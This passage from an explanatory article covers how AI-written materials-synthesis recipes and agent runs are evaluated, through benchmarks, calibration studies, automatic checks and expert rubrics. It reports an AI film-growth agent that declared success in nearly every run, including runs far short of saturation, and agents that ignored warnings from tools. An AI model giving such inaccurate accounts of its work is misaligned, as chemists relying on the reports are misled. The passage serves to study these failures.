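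The evidence is also thin. The researchers ran each version of each task once, and in the first task they changed two things together, so we can't tell whether the paper or the longer simulations made the difference. They didn't synthesise anything, so the comparisons with synthesis recipes are untested analogies. The one-picosecond simulation is comparable to a furnace recipe with too short a firing time, and a model could miss a step such as drying lanthanum oxide for the same reason.

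### When nothing reports an error

Software gives a model at least some feedback. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) turned 15 recent studies into 94 simulation tasks and compared how agents fail with and without that feedback. Like the earlier study, it covers simulation, and the two are not fully independent because they share authors and most of the agents ran on MatClaw. In some tasks the agent only wrote the input files for a program, while in the longer workflows it ran every program itself and used the results in the next step.

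The researchers classified the failures of three models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of their 144 workflow runs, 50 failed:

| Cause of failure | Failed workflow runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong choice of physics | 16 |
| Right choice, carried out wrongly | 22 |
| Time limit or unclassified | 12 |
| Wrong use of the software | 0 |

The first two rows are scientific errors, 38 in all. In the workflows, the models made no errors in using the software. The same models made 18 such errors in the single tasks, all where the agent wrote an input file without running it. An agent that runs the program sees the error message and can correct the file. This feedback seems to remove mistakes the software can detect but not scientific ones. The pattern is clear, although the comparison isn't controlled, since workflows and single tasks differ in other ways.

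Asking a chatbot for a recipe is much like having an agent write an input file that it never runs. Preparing input files was the hardest kind of single task for these three models. They passed 37% to 77% of them, while the two stronger models passed at least 96% of the tasks that involved running a calculation or analysing its output.

An agent may overlook a clear sign of trouble in its own output. One workflow for studying magnetism in chromium nitride included a step that describes the electrons as compact clouds around the atoms. In the successful runs, these clouds had a spread of 25 to 28 Å². In nine of the 15 failed runs, the agent used unsuitable settings, and either the spread reached 105 to 215 Å² or the calculation did not converge. The output showed the anomaly in all nine runs, but the agent continued to the next step. The magnetic constants it calculated were off by as much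 as 116%.

Zhang and colleagues think that researchers learn to spot such values through practice and seldom write down how, so this knowledge rarely appears in language models' training data. They acknowledge that this is speculation. The experiment shows that the agents missed the anomaly, but not why. They may not have learned the normal range, or they may have learned it but not compared the value with it.

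Another result suggests that gaps in documentation cause shared errors. One task required an input line with an element name for each of six atom types. The manual gave no rule for the number of names, and its only example had two atom types. All four agents in the main comparison wrote two names, and so did all 15 repeat runs by three of them. If the same happens with synthesis recipes, agreement among several models is weaker evidence that a recipe is correct than it seems, because the models may all have copied the same incomplete source.

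Newer models did better. Gemini 4 Argon passed all 24 workflow runs when the prompt explained the method and 21 of 24 when it left out part of the explanation. The best model in the study passed 92 of the 94 single tasks. So the high failure rates above don't apply to every current model, at least for simulations whose methods have already been published.

### An agent that nearly always reports success

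The film-growth agent that kept declaring success while its dose times varied is a closer match to synthesis, although its reactor was also simulated. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes tests of the agent on five processes, using OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5 and a first guess of 0.2 or 2 seconds for both gases. The agent ran ten times under each combination of these conditions and reported success in 199 of the 200 runs.

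In the basic version of the simulation, the growth per cycle follows this equation:

growth = G × (1 − e^(−k₁t₁)) × (1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)))

G is the saturated growth, t₁ and t₂ are the two dose times, and k₁ and k₂ describe how quickly each gas reacts with the surface. For a fast process with k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 4 per second, two doses of 0.2 seconds give 42% of the saturated growth. Doses of 0.87 and 1.1 seconds give 97.5%, and two doses of 1.8 seconds give 99.9%. GPT-5 settled on averages of 0.87 and 1.1 seconds when the first guess was short, and 1.8 seconds for both doses when it was long. Both answers are defensible, because growth approaches saturation without reaching it and the sample prompt sets no threshold for "saturated". Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from the task being loosely defined.

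That excuse doesn't cover the slowest process, in which both gases need doses of at least five seconds:

| Model | First guess | Average precursor dose | Average second dose | Average share of saturated growth | Runs reporting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.2 s | 3.2 s | 3.6 s | 92% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.2 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s | 86% | 10 of 10 |
| o3 | 2 s | 5.3 s | 4.8 s | 99% | 10 of 10 |
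| GPT-5 | 2 s | 5.5 s | 4.7 s | 99% | 10 of 10 |

At 86% of saturated growth, 100 cycles meant to produce a 10-nanometre film would produce about 8.6 nanometres. The agent reported success for these runs just as it did for runs at 99%, so a chemist reading its reports could not have told them apart.

Yanguas-Gil also read the agent's written reasoning and found its logic sound. The agent described saturation correctly and searched for it sensibly, but its earlier choices of what to measure sometimes led it to wrong conclusions. Starting from very short doses seems to have made it stop too early. A chemist would probably have found the reasoning convincing, so checking whether the reasoning looks sound is poor protection against this kind of error.

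### How well stated confidence matches correctness

The agent could report only success or failure. A chemist can also ask a model for a probability. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), for example, prompts the model to include a confidence level between 0.0 and 1.0 with each answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question, and a sample reply gives 0.8.

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two common measures. The expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. The Brier score averages (c − z)² over all answers, where c is the stated confidence and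 z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

Suppose a model writes ten recipes and six of them work:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 90% for the six that work, 10% for the four that don't | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A model's confidence can warn a chemist about a particular recipe only if it is lower for bad recipes than for good ones. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee this, so a perfectly calibrated model can be no help in choosing a recipe, while a model with a worse calibration error can be far more useful.

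Models tested on ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, gave overconfident answers, its developers reported in 2025. More recent results come from general questions and don't all agree. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose clearly with accuracy, and that the link was stronger for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. But confidence did not fall enough when questions became harder. If the same holds for chemistry, a model's warnings would be weakest for unusual materials, where a chemist needs them most.

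*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference in models' confidence between right and wrong answers. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but reached 60% when it was presented as the model's own. A chemist might therefore get a more critical reading by pasting a generated recipe into a new conversation as their own work, although the study did not test recipes.

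Greater ability doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true odds of being right.

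It is less certain why models misstate their confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated confidence is just more generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often they themselves are right. The paper is making a case for a rival kind of model and has no experiment of its own to support this explanation, which is probably incomplete. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside the models that estimates whether an answer is correct, but the stated confidence did not match it. Adjusting the output to follow that signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. So a model can hold some information about its own errors that its stated confidence does not convey.

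### Models that do express doubt

Models sometimes flag their weak points. In Anthropic's blind test of organic routes, the models flagged some of the same steps that the professors doubted. Other researchers have built systems that attach a measure of uncertainty to each suggested experiment.

*Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (Ranković, Griffiths and Schwaller, 2025) presents an optimizer called GOLLuM. The final paper appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in August 2026. Its premise is that language models lack calibrated uncertainty on their own, so GOLLuM gets it from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a result for each untried experiment and attaches a margin of error. The margin is wider for experiments less similar to those already measured. In the simplest case, one exact measurement reduces the uncertainty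 about a new experiment to √(1 − r²) of its initial value, where r is the correlation between the two experiments. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the uncertainty to 44%, while a correlation of 0.1 leaves more than 99% of it.

In GOLLuM, a language model turns written descriptions of experiments into positions on a map, and training moves experiments with similar results closer together. *An AI capable of doubt can optimize scientific discovery*, published by EPFL, the Swiss university where the team works, describes tests on 23 benchmark tasks in chemistry and materials. With a budget of 50 experiments, 36.3% of GOLLuM's choices were among the best 5% of all possible outcomes, against 29.7% for a conventional method. When the team asked language models to choose experiments directly, the models failed between 10% and about 80% of the time because they invented chemical structures, repeated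 earlier conditions or went outside the permitted options. Software can catch most of those errors, so the failure rates are little help in estimating how often a valid suggestion is silently wrong.

*Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) got uncertainty estimates from unmodified models such as GPT-4o by including earlier results in the prompt. This is stronger evidence that language models can give useful uncertainty estimates, because it required no retraining. Both methods still depend on measured results, and each GOLLuM run began with ten. They suit a chemist improving a reaction that already has some data, but someone asking for the first recipe for a new material has no such measurements to give the model.

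## Which errors do automatic checks catch?

Any check before the first furnace run can use only the text of the recipe, published recipes or calculated energies. The fastest checks take a fraction of a second and test only whether the text is well formed. The slowest estimate which compounds the precursors are likely to form, which can take hours of computing for each material.

### Format, units and ranges

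A format check parses the recipe and confirms that every required field holds the right kind of entry. A unit check confirms that masses are in grams and temperatures in degrees, and a range check rejects values outside fixed limits. These checks catch broken JSON, empty fields and some misplaced decimal points.

Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, applied a range check to recipes that GPT-4.1 had written for thousands of ceramics. The recipes have two heating stages: calcination, which forms the compound, and sintering, which makes it dense. The team discarded recipes with calcination below 300 °C or sintering below 500 °C, which removed 925 of 29,473 recipes, about 3%. A recipe for firing Li7La3Zr2O12 at 550 °C would have passed both limits, although that temperature is far too low to make the compound.

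One program can accept a unit error that makes the next program fail. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 1,078 chemistry tasks and the software to carry them out. In one task, a conversion tool put a molecule in a simulation box about 65 nanometres wide instead of 6.5. The program that prepares the simulation accepted the file, but the simulation ran out of memory, and the agent then found the mistake. With a smaller error, the simulation might have run normally.

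Format checks also reject good work. In another *Crucible* task, an agent running GLM-5.3 had ten routes to an organic molecule, all of which had passed the benchmark's route checker. The agent closed a bracket too early when it retyped them for submission, so it scored zero, though the failure was easy to notice and repair.

An error is harder to notice when it produces a valid structure. An agent running MiMo-V2.6-Flash tried to suggest DMAP, a common catalyst, but put one nitrogen atom in the wrong position on the ring when it wrote the structure in SMILES, a text code for molecules. The result was a real compound with the same chemical formula as DMAP, so the chemistry toolkit read it without an error. Only a comparison with the recorded catalyst exposed the mistake.

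### Balanced equations

A balance check counts the atoms of each element on both sides of the equation. It catches a missing precursor or a wrong proportion, and with a little more arithmetic it catches wrong masses. It can't account for everything that happens in the furnace. The Li7La3Zr2O12 recipe, for example, was balanced but left out the extra lithium and the drying step.

The choice of precursor can also spoil a balanced recipe. Szymanski, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the regime of thermodynamic control for solid-state reactions*, made lithium niobate from two different sources of lithium:

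2 LiOH + Nb2O5 → 2 LiNbO3 + H2O

Li2CO3 + Nb2O5 → 2 LiNbO3 + CO2

Both equations balance, and both mixtures contain one lithium atom per niobium atom, as the target does. The team held each mixture at 700 °C for three hours and followed the reaction by X-ray diffraction. The carbonate gave 87% lithium niobate but the hydroxide only 62%. With the hydroxide, the lithium-rich compound Li3NbO4 formed first and was slow to turn into the target.

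A check is also of little use if the model can ignore the result. In a *Crucible* task on identifying a molecule, a tool reported that the agent's preferred structure had the wrong formula. The agent still ranked it first and put a structure with the right formula second. Having the control program reject such an answer automatically would probably be safer.

### Similarity to an expert's answer

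Text similarity compares a generated answer with one written by an expert. The simplest version counts shared words. Suppose the expert wrote "Fire at 1100 °C in air for eight hours", which is nine words if "°C" counts as one:

| Generated instruction | Expert's words it contains | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at 550 °C in air for eight hours | 8 of 9 (89%) | No |
| Heat to 1100 °C for 8 h under air | 4 of 9 (44%) | Yes |

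BERTScore, a more advanced measure, represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each word in the expert's answer to the closest word in the generated one and averages the similarities, so it gives credit for "heat" in place of "fire". But two different temperatures in similar sentences can also count as similar, so the score may barely drop when the generated recipe gives the wrong temperature.

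Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in materials science*, compared BERTScore and two other automatic graders with human experts. A specialist wrote 20 questions about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, mostly on how to make it and its derivatives. Three experts agreed on reference answers. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, answered every question twice, once from memory and once with passages retrieved from a collection of 300 papers. Nine experts, three per answer, graded the 80 answers from 0 to 10 without knowing which model had written them.

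The second automatic grader, RAGAS, used GPT-4o to split the reference answer into separate claims and count how many appeared in the generated answer. The third grader was GPT-4o itself, given the same instructions as the experts.

| Grader | Average score | Standard deviation | Gain from retrieved papers, Gemini | Gain from retrieved papers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 6.41 | 1.89 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
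| Model judge | 6.00 | 2.24 | Negative | Almost none |
| BERTScore | 5.89 | 0.70 | Not stated | Not stated |
| RAGAS | 3.76 | 2.38 | 0.52 | 1.03 |

BERTScore's average was close to the experts', but most of its scores fell between 5.19 and 6.59, a range that held only 24% of the experts' scores. It therefore hardly separated good answers from bad ones. The model judge came closest to the experts' average and spread, but it rated Gemini's answers from memory higher than those based on papers, while the experts did the opposite.

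RAGAS scored answers far too low, but its estimate of how much the papers helped was almost exactly the same as the experts'. This agreement comes from only two comparisons of 20 questions each, so some of it could be luck. Cho and colleagues recommend using RAGAS to compare systems and human experts to decide whether a system is good enough to use.

The version of RAGAS in this test counts how many of the expert's claims appear in the answer, and extra claims don't lower the score. A recipe with every correct step plus one ruinous extra step could therefore get full marks. The study also involved no laboratory work. It measured how closely the programs agreed with experts, who may have approved answers that would fail in practice.

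### Matching a published recipe

Reference matching compares individual entries, such as precursors and temperatures, with those in a published recipe. This avoids problems caused by differences in wording, and a program can do it for thousands of recipes.

Prein and colleagues tested seven language models on 1,000 solid-state reactions collected from the literature. Each prompt included 40 example recipes, and a suggestion counted only if it contained exactly the recorded precursors. GPT-4.1, the best of the seven, put the recorded set first in 53.8% of cases and among its first five suggestions in 66.1%.

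On another 1,000 recipes, GPT-4.1 also predicted calcination temperatures best, with an average error just under 126 °C. The weakest model's average error was 152 °C. Sintering temperatures were easier to predict, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came within 101 °C on average. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the team acknowledges that they may have seen the same recipes in training. The results therefore show how well the models recall published recipes more than how well they would predict temperatures for a new material.

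An average error can't show whether a particular recipe works. Suppose two models each write four recipes, and each target forms only within 50 °C of the recorded temperature:

| Model | Temperature errors | Average error | Recipes that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100 °C | 100 °C | 0 of 4 |
| B | 10, 20, 30, 340 °C | 100 °C | 3 of 4 |

If the targets tolerated errors of up to 150 °C, all four of model A's recipes would work, and three of model B's still would. The average stays the same in every case.

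The root-mean-square error gives more weight to large misses and equals the average error only when all misses are the same size. In the example, it is 100 °C for model A and 171 °C for model B. For GPT-4.1's calcination temperatures, it was 174 °C, while the average error was 126 °C, so some of its recipes were off by much more than the average.

The right temperature also depends on the rest of the recipe. Prein and colleagues cite a study of barium titanate, a common electronic ceramic, in which an extra hour of milling lowered the required calcination temperature by more than 100 °C. A temperature 100 °C below the reference could therefore be a mistake or suit a more finely milled powder.

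A new material may have no existing recipe to compare against, but a program could still compare the proposed temperature with a predicted one. The same team trained a specialised model, SyntMTE, which predicted sintering temperatures with an average error of 73 °C. They removed every version of Li7La3Zr2O12 from its training data, then used it to predict temperatures for doped versions. For the bismuth-doped ceramic it predicted 880 to 980 °C, close to the roughly 900 °C that chemists use, but its prediction for the gadolinium-doped one was too optimistic. Such a model would probably flag a firing at 550 °C, though the team did not test it for screening recipes.

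### When a different recipe counts as wrong

One target can have many good recipes, so checking against a single reference also rejects recipes that might work. For lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, Prein and colleagues list ten precursor pairs suggested by GPT-4.1 and mark at least five as valid. A check that required an exact match with one published recipe would accept only one of them. The team therefore treats its match rates as a lower bound on performance.

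*Crucible* has the same problem with organic molecules. In 100 of its tasks, an agent could submit up to ten routes to a target, and it got credit only if one was identical to the route in a patent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest on these tasks, with 31%. GLM-5.3, which had the highest score on the whole benchmark, got 20%. The test did not include the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which might do better.

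Liu and colleagues classed valid answers that differed from the reference as one type of failure. The two DeepSeek models lost more credit for valid routes that differed from the patent than for unusable routes. A route counted as valid if it passed the software's rules and started from chemicals in the permitted stock. Nobody tried these routes in a laboratory, so some could be silent failures, and comparing them with the patent can't distinguish silent failures from good alternatives.

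In one task, an agent running GLM-5.3-Flash submitted ten routes. The first three differed only in the reagent that closes a ring. The third matched the patent, so the agent got full credit. If it had submitted only the first two, it would have scored zero for nearly the same chemistry.

References can also be wrong. The reaction database behind some of the tasks lists palladium, a metal catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. Liu and colleagues also removed 52,940 reactions whose reported conditions contradicted each other. A laboratory that checked recipes against the raw database could reject a correct recipe because of a mistake in the record.

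Another option is to have a model predict the yield, which needs no reference recipe. *Crucible* tested this on 50 reactions with measured yields and accepted any prediction within ten percentage points. The best model was right 26% of the time, no better than predicting a yield of 83% for every reaction. The models did worst on reactions with yields below 20%, the ones a chemist would most want to avoid. Only one of 140 predictions for these reactions was close enough. In one case, GLM-5.3 considered whether an ingredient might disable the catalyst, ruled that out and predicted a yield of 80%, when the measured yield was 0.5%.

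### Energy above the hull and selectivity

Thermodynamic checks use calculated energies instead of published recipes, so they also work for materials that nobody has made. The most common one tests whether the target is stable. A program searches known compounds of the same elements for the lowest-energy mixture with the target's overall composition. The lowest energies across all compositions form a boundary called the convex hull. The target's energy above the hull is how much more energy per atom it has than that mixture.

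A value of zero means no known mixture is lower in energy. A positive value means the target could release energy by turning into something else, though this may be too slow to matter. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure but lasts indefinitely. Researchers usually give the value in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom (meV/atom). 60 meV/atom is about 6 kilojoules per mole of atoms.

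Checking the target material's energy above the hull can catch a request for an implausible material, but it can't distinguish a good recipe from a bad one. Li7La3Zr2O12 has the same energy above the hull whether the recipe calls for 1100 °C or 550 °C.

Reaction selectivity does depend on the recipe. It measures how strongly a set of precursors favours the target over other products. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, combine three energies into one score:

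Γ = w₀ΔG + w₁C₁ + w₂C₂

ΔG is the energy change when the precursors form the target, and is negative if the reaction releases energy. C₁ compares the target with the most favourable competing product. C₂ measures how readily the finished target reacts with leftover precursors to form impurities. The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ set how much each term counts, and a lower score is better.

Selectivity scores can reveal differences between recipes that the stability of their targets does not. The lanthanum oxides LaNb3O9 and LaGaO3 are almost equally stable, at 31 and 33 meV/atom above the hull, but their published recipes have selectivity scores of 102 and 40 meV/atom. The precursors for LaNb3O9 have a much stronger tendency to form a competing compound, LaNbO4.

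To set a limit, Schlesinger and colleagues scored 2,495 successful published reactions for selectivity. About 92% scored below 100 meV/atom, so the team treats higher values as a warning. They use the same limit for energy above the hull. The selectivity limit would wrongly flag about one published success in twelve, including the recipe for LaNb3O9. *Assessing Thermodynamic Selectivity of Solid-State Reactions* (2023), which introduced the competition measures, notes that reactions with poor scores can still succeed. The literature contains too few failed attempts to estimate how many bad recipes the limit would catch.

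The team then used these limits to assess four machine-learning programs that predict whether a material can be made, testing them on 2,673 hypothetical oxides from a generative model. About 40% of the oxides were within the stability limit, and only 16% met both limits. Three of the four programs classed many more as possible to make (50%, 72% and 77%). They accepted between 39% and 66% of the 679 materials more than 200 meV/atom above the hull, where a successful synthesis would be exceptional.

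The fourth program, SynthNN, accepted 14%, close to the 16% that met both limits, but it accepted only about 40% of the materials within those limits. No one has tried to make these oxides, and "too optimistic" here means compared with approximate thermodynamic limits. The programs are also not language models and don't read recipes, so they would not detect a wrong firing time or a missing step.

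### How often energy decides the product

Even accurate energies aren't always enough to predict which product forms. A product that is far more favourable than the rest usually forms first, which researchers call thermodynamic control. When several products are similarly favourable, the result depends on kinetics, such as how fast atoms move through the solid and how easily each new crystal starts to grow.

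Szymanski and colleagues heated 37 pairs of precursors to find out when the most favourable product forms first. In 14 pairs, that product was favoured over the next by at least 60 meV/atom, and it formed first every time. When the gap was smaller, it often did not. The team then calculated the gap for 699,189 possible pairs of reactants at 600 °C and found that 105,652 of them, about 15%, were above the 60 meV/atom threshold. Without halides (compounds of elements such as chlorine and bromine), the share fell to 12%.

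The 15% is a rough estimate. The team set the threshold using the same 37 reactions that support it. All of those reactions formed oxides of lithium or sodium with another metal, so the threshold could be different for other chemistry. The rule also predicts only the first product, which may react further.

The check gives a clear answer for only one of the two lithium niobate recipes. With lithium hydroxide, the calculation favors the unwanted Li3NbO4 over the target by 65 meV/atom and correctly predicts that it forms first. This would warn a chemist about a recipe that passes the balance check. With lithium carbonate, the calculation still favors Li3NbO4, but by only 5 meV/atom, and the target formed first. According to *Ion correlations explain kinetic selectivity in diffusion-limited solid state synthesis reactions* (2025), barium titanate's strongest competitor is favored over it by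 about 51 meV/atom, which is below the threshold, so this case is also uncertain.

A simpler check calculates only whether the precursors would release energy by reacting. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this check. Their automated laboratory heated 1,035 pairs of common precursors and got usable powder from 1,000 of them. The calculations predicted a favourable reaction for 69.3% of the pairs, but only 25.3% formed a compound containing elements from both precursors. About 30% of the pairs with a favourable energy reacted, compared with 14% of the others (43 pairs).

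Many of the unreactive pairs might have reacted at a higher temperature. The team set each temperature by Tammann's rule, which estimates that a reaction starts at two-thirds of the lowest precursor melting point in kelvin. On 26 reactions with a known starting temperature, the rule was off by 131 °C on average. A statistical model that used reaction energy and two measures based on the precursors' melting points reduced the average error to 88 °C, and adding 29 more descriptors didn't help.

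Tammann's rule would also miss the error in the 550 °C recipe for Li7La3Zr2O12. The rule estimates the temperature at which the powders start to react as two-thirds of the lowest precursor melting point, in kelvin. Of the three precursors, lithium carbonate has the lowest melting point, 723 °C (996 K), so the estimate is 664 K, or about 391 °C. The recipe would pass by more than 150 °C, even though this ceramic needs a much hotter furnace to form.

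## How do experts turn their judgement into a rubric?

A ceramist would reject a recipe that fires Li7La3Zr2O12 at 550 °C, although that recipe can pass a range check and a melting-point check. A rubric puts the ceramist's objection into writing, so that other people can apply it to recipes the ceramist never sees. Building one takes five steps:

1. List the ways a recipe for the target can fail.
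2. Write each one as a question that a reader can answer from the text.
3. Decide how much each question counts, and which ones are blocking criteria.
4. Have several experts grade the same recipes independently.
5. Measure how well they agree, then reword or drop the questions that caused trouble.

Some of the best-documented examples of these steps come from physics, medicine and aerospace research, so their figures may not carry over to recipes.

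### Naming the failures

Specialists and software developers notice different errors, so it helps if both contribute to the list. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had two scientists ask a language model 68 questions about papers the scientists had written and comment on every answer. The scientists and a developer then sorted the comments into 49 types of error. Both sides found 20 of these types, the scientists alone found 15, and the developer alone found 14. For one answer, the developer noted a lack of detail, while the scientist also recognised a mistake about the order of equipment tests. The whole team later merged the 49 types into 20 patterns.

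With a furnace recipe, a developer would probably notice an empty field and a ceramist would notice the missing lithium.

Experts then turn each failure into a question with one answer, such as "Is the highest temperature between 1000 and 1150 °C?" Someone who has never fired a ceramic can answer this, because the expert has already used their judgement to choose the range. If the question were "Is the firing temperature suitable?", every reader would have to decide what suitable means.

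A second specialist can then check the questions. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. Each task requires an AI agent to carry out a project and write a paper about it, and the physicist who did the original work writes the rubric. A reviewer from a related field checks that the rubric contains insight that only someone who did the research would have. The reviewer also reads at least three trial runs, looking for good work that failed and bad work that passed. Fewer than a third of the 182 tasks submitted got through the full review.

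### A ten-item rubric for Li7La3Zr2O12

The example rubric below applies these steps to a solid-state recipe for the plain ceramic. A ceramist might well choose other limits and weights.

| | Question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the target plain Li7La3Zr2O12, with no dopant? | Blocking |
| 2 | Does the recipe name every starting material and its purity? | 2 |
| 3 | Do the amounts of lanthanum and zirconium match the formula to within 2%? | Blocking |
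| 4 | Does the recipe add 5 to 15% extra lithium, or explain how it prevents lithium loss? | Blocking |
| 5 | Does it dry the lanthanum oxide shortly before weighing? | 8 |
| 6 | Does it give the grinding method and time? | 3 |
| 7 | Does it give the temperature, time and atmosphere of the first firing? | 3 |
| 8 | Does it grind the powder again between firings? | 4 |
| 9 | Does the final firing reach 1000 to 1150 °C? | Blocking |
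| 10 | Does it call for X-ray diffraction and state a minimum phase purity? | 5 |

The simplest way to score a recipe is to ignore the last column and give one point per question. A recipe that fails only the lithium question then scores 90%, the same as one that leaves out only the grinding time. A chemist can easily choose a grinding time, but the missing lithium could spoil the batch.

Weights help, but they have to increase as questions are added to the rubric. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, the lithium question has weight w, and there are n other questions of weight 1. A recipe that fails only the lithium question scores n / (n + w), which is below 80% only if w is greater than n/4. With nine other questions, a weight of 3 is enough. With 40, the weight would have to be more than 10, whereas a blocking criterion works for a rubric of any length.

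FrontierPhysics combines the two. Each ordinary criterion gets a mark s of 0 (absent or wrong), 1 (partly met) or 2 (fully met), and a weight w from 1 to 10. If the work passes every blocking criterion and a separate program finds its numerical results correct, the score is:

score = 100 × Σ(w × s) / (2 × Σw)

Otherwise the score is zero. Blocking criteria earn no points, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for failing one. Applied to the garnet rubric, without the separate numerical program, this formula separates three recipes that simple addition would rank equally:

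| The recipe's only fault | One point per question | Blocking criteria and weights |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for lithium loss | 90% | 0 (rejected) |
| No drying step | 90% | 68% |
| Grinding method but no grinding time | 90% | 94% |

A question should be blocking only if failing it would be enough to ruin the product and a sound recipe is unlikely to fail it. The drying question doesn't meet that standard, because a recipe without a drying step can work with a fresh jar of oxide. The lithium question meets it only because it doesn't insist on exactly 10% extra. Lithium losses vary between firings, so requiring an exact figure would reject good recipes.

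Blocking criteria can greatly lower a model's pass rate. In FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5.5 got all the numerical checks right in 45.8% of its runs, but only 27.4% of its runs also met every blocking criterion. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 31.5% and 8.3%, so about three-quarters of its runs with correct numbers failed at least one requirement that a physicist considered essential. These were physics projects, and the ratio could be very different for recipes.

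### Grades from 1 to 5

Chemists have tried several designs. ALDBench, the set of 70 questions on atomic layer deposition, uses a short rubric that fits any question in the field. Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis*, describe how they built it. Six specialists wrote the questions independently, and the team edited them only so that each asked one thing with a verifiable answer. Seven specialists then graded GPT-4o's answers on four criteria:

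| Criterion | A grade of 1 means | A grade of 5 means | Average grade | Questions with at least one grade of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Very low quality | Excellent | 3.7 | 36% |
| Specificity | Too broad | Targeted | 3.6 | 41% |
| Relevance | Irrelevant fluff | Relevant answer | 3.7 | 40% |
| Accuracy | All made up | All correct | 3.9 | 26% |

The answers had a seemingly acceptable average quality of 3.7, but at least one specialist gave a poor grade to the answer for 25 of the 70 questions. A chemist with one recipe to carry out can learn little about that recipe from the average.

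The separate criteria were more useful. The answers scored higher for accuracy than for specificity, which fits the specialists' complaint that many were correct but vague. For example, the model gave a range for the growth per cycle of zinc oxide when the specialists expected a precise value. It also tended to list precursors and second gases as if any pair would work together, when often they don't.

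The specialists also rated the questions for specificity, and they tended to give lower accuracy grades to answers to more specific questions. For questions that a specialist rated 4 or 5 for specificity, 61% of the accuracy grades were 4 or 5 (53 of 87). For the other questions, the share was 78% (115 of 148). These percentages assume that the labels in the paper's appendix are swapped, because as printed they contradict the average accuracy of 3.9. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007), but several specialists often graded the same answer, so the grades are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

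Question difficulty had no clear effect on accuracy. Difficulty and specificity were also nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), so an easy question can still require an exact number. Tests of models on recipes should therefore include simple requests for exact values, such as a purge time, as well as hard questions.

The weakness of this design is its lack of blocking criteria. The team found at least five answers with suspected inventions, such as cobalt nitrate as a precursor for cobalt oxide films. An answer that listed cobalt nitrate alongside four good precursors could reasonably get a 4 for accuracy, although a chemist might pick the cobalt nitrate. The specialists based their suspicions on a literature search and did not try to grow the films, so some of these processes might work.

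### Separate scores for logic and numbers

An expert can grade a recipe's plan and its numbers separately. Aobo Zhang, a chemist at Tsinghua University, did this in *A Chemically-Aware Validation Framework for Benchmarking Large Language Models* for recipes for single-atom catalysts, in which isolated metal atoms sit on a solid support. A "framework score" measures whether the steps make chemical sense, and a weighted "detail score" measures whether values such as temperatures and amounts are right. The difference between the two scores indicates how much worse a model is at giving the right values than at planning the steps.

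The garnet recipe at 550 °C, for example, has its steps in the right order, so it could get 100% for logic. If the detail score covered five values of equal weight and only the peak temperature was wrong, the recipe would get 80% for detail, 20 points below its logic score. If the peak temperature carried half the total weight, the gap would be 50 points. The size of the gap depends heavily on the experts' weights, so gaps from different rubrics aren't comparable.

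Zhang reports a gap between sound concepts and precise parameters, but the paper's abstract doesn't quantify it. In *Mechanisms of Matter*, Pu, Lin and Chen (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a benchmark covering eight areas of nanomaterial synthesis. The models handled abstract logic well but often failed to connect it to physical and chemical principles. Prompts that directed the models to those principles worked better than a standard request to reason step by step.

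These results suggest that a chemist can work with a recipe whose logic is sound but whose numbers are doubtful, by looking up the numbers or measuring them in a small trial. Better numbers won't help if the logic is wrong. Zhang also concludes that the reasoning ability a model gains from broad training matters more for accuracy than learning the style of papers in the field. If that is right, reading like a methods section doesn't make a recipe more trustworthy, and a general score for how professional it looks would reward the wrong quality.

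### Checklists based on an expert's answer

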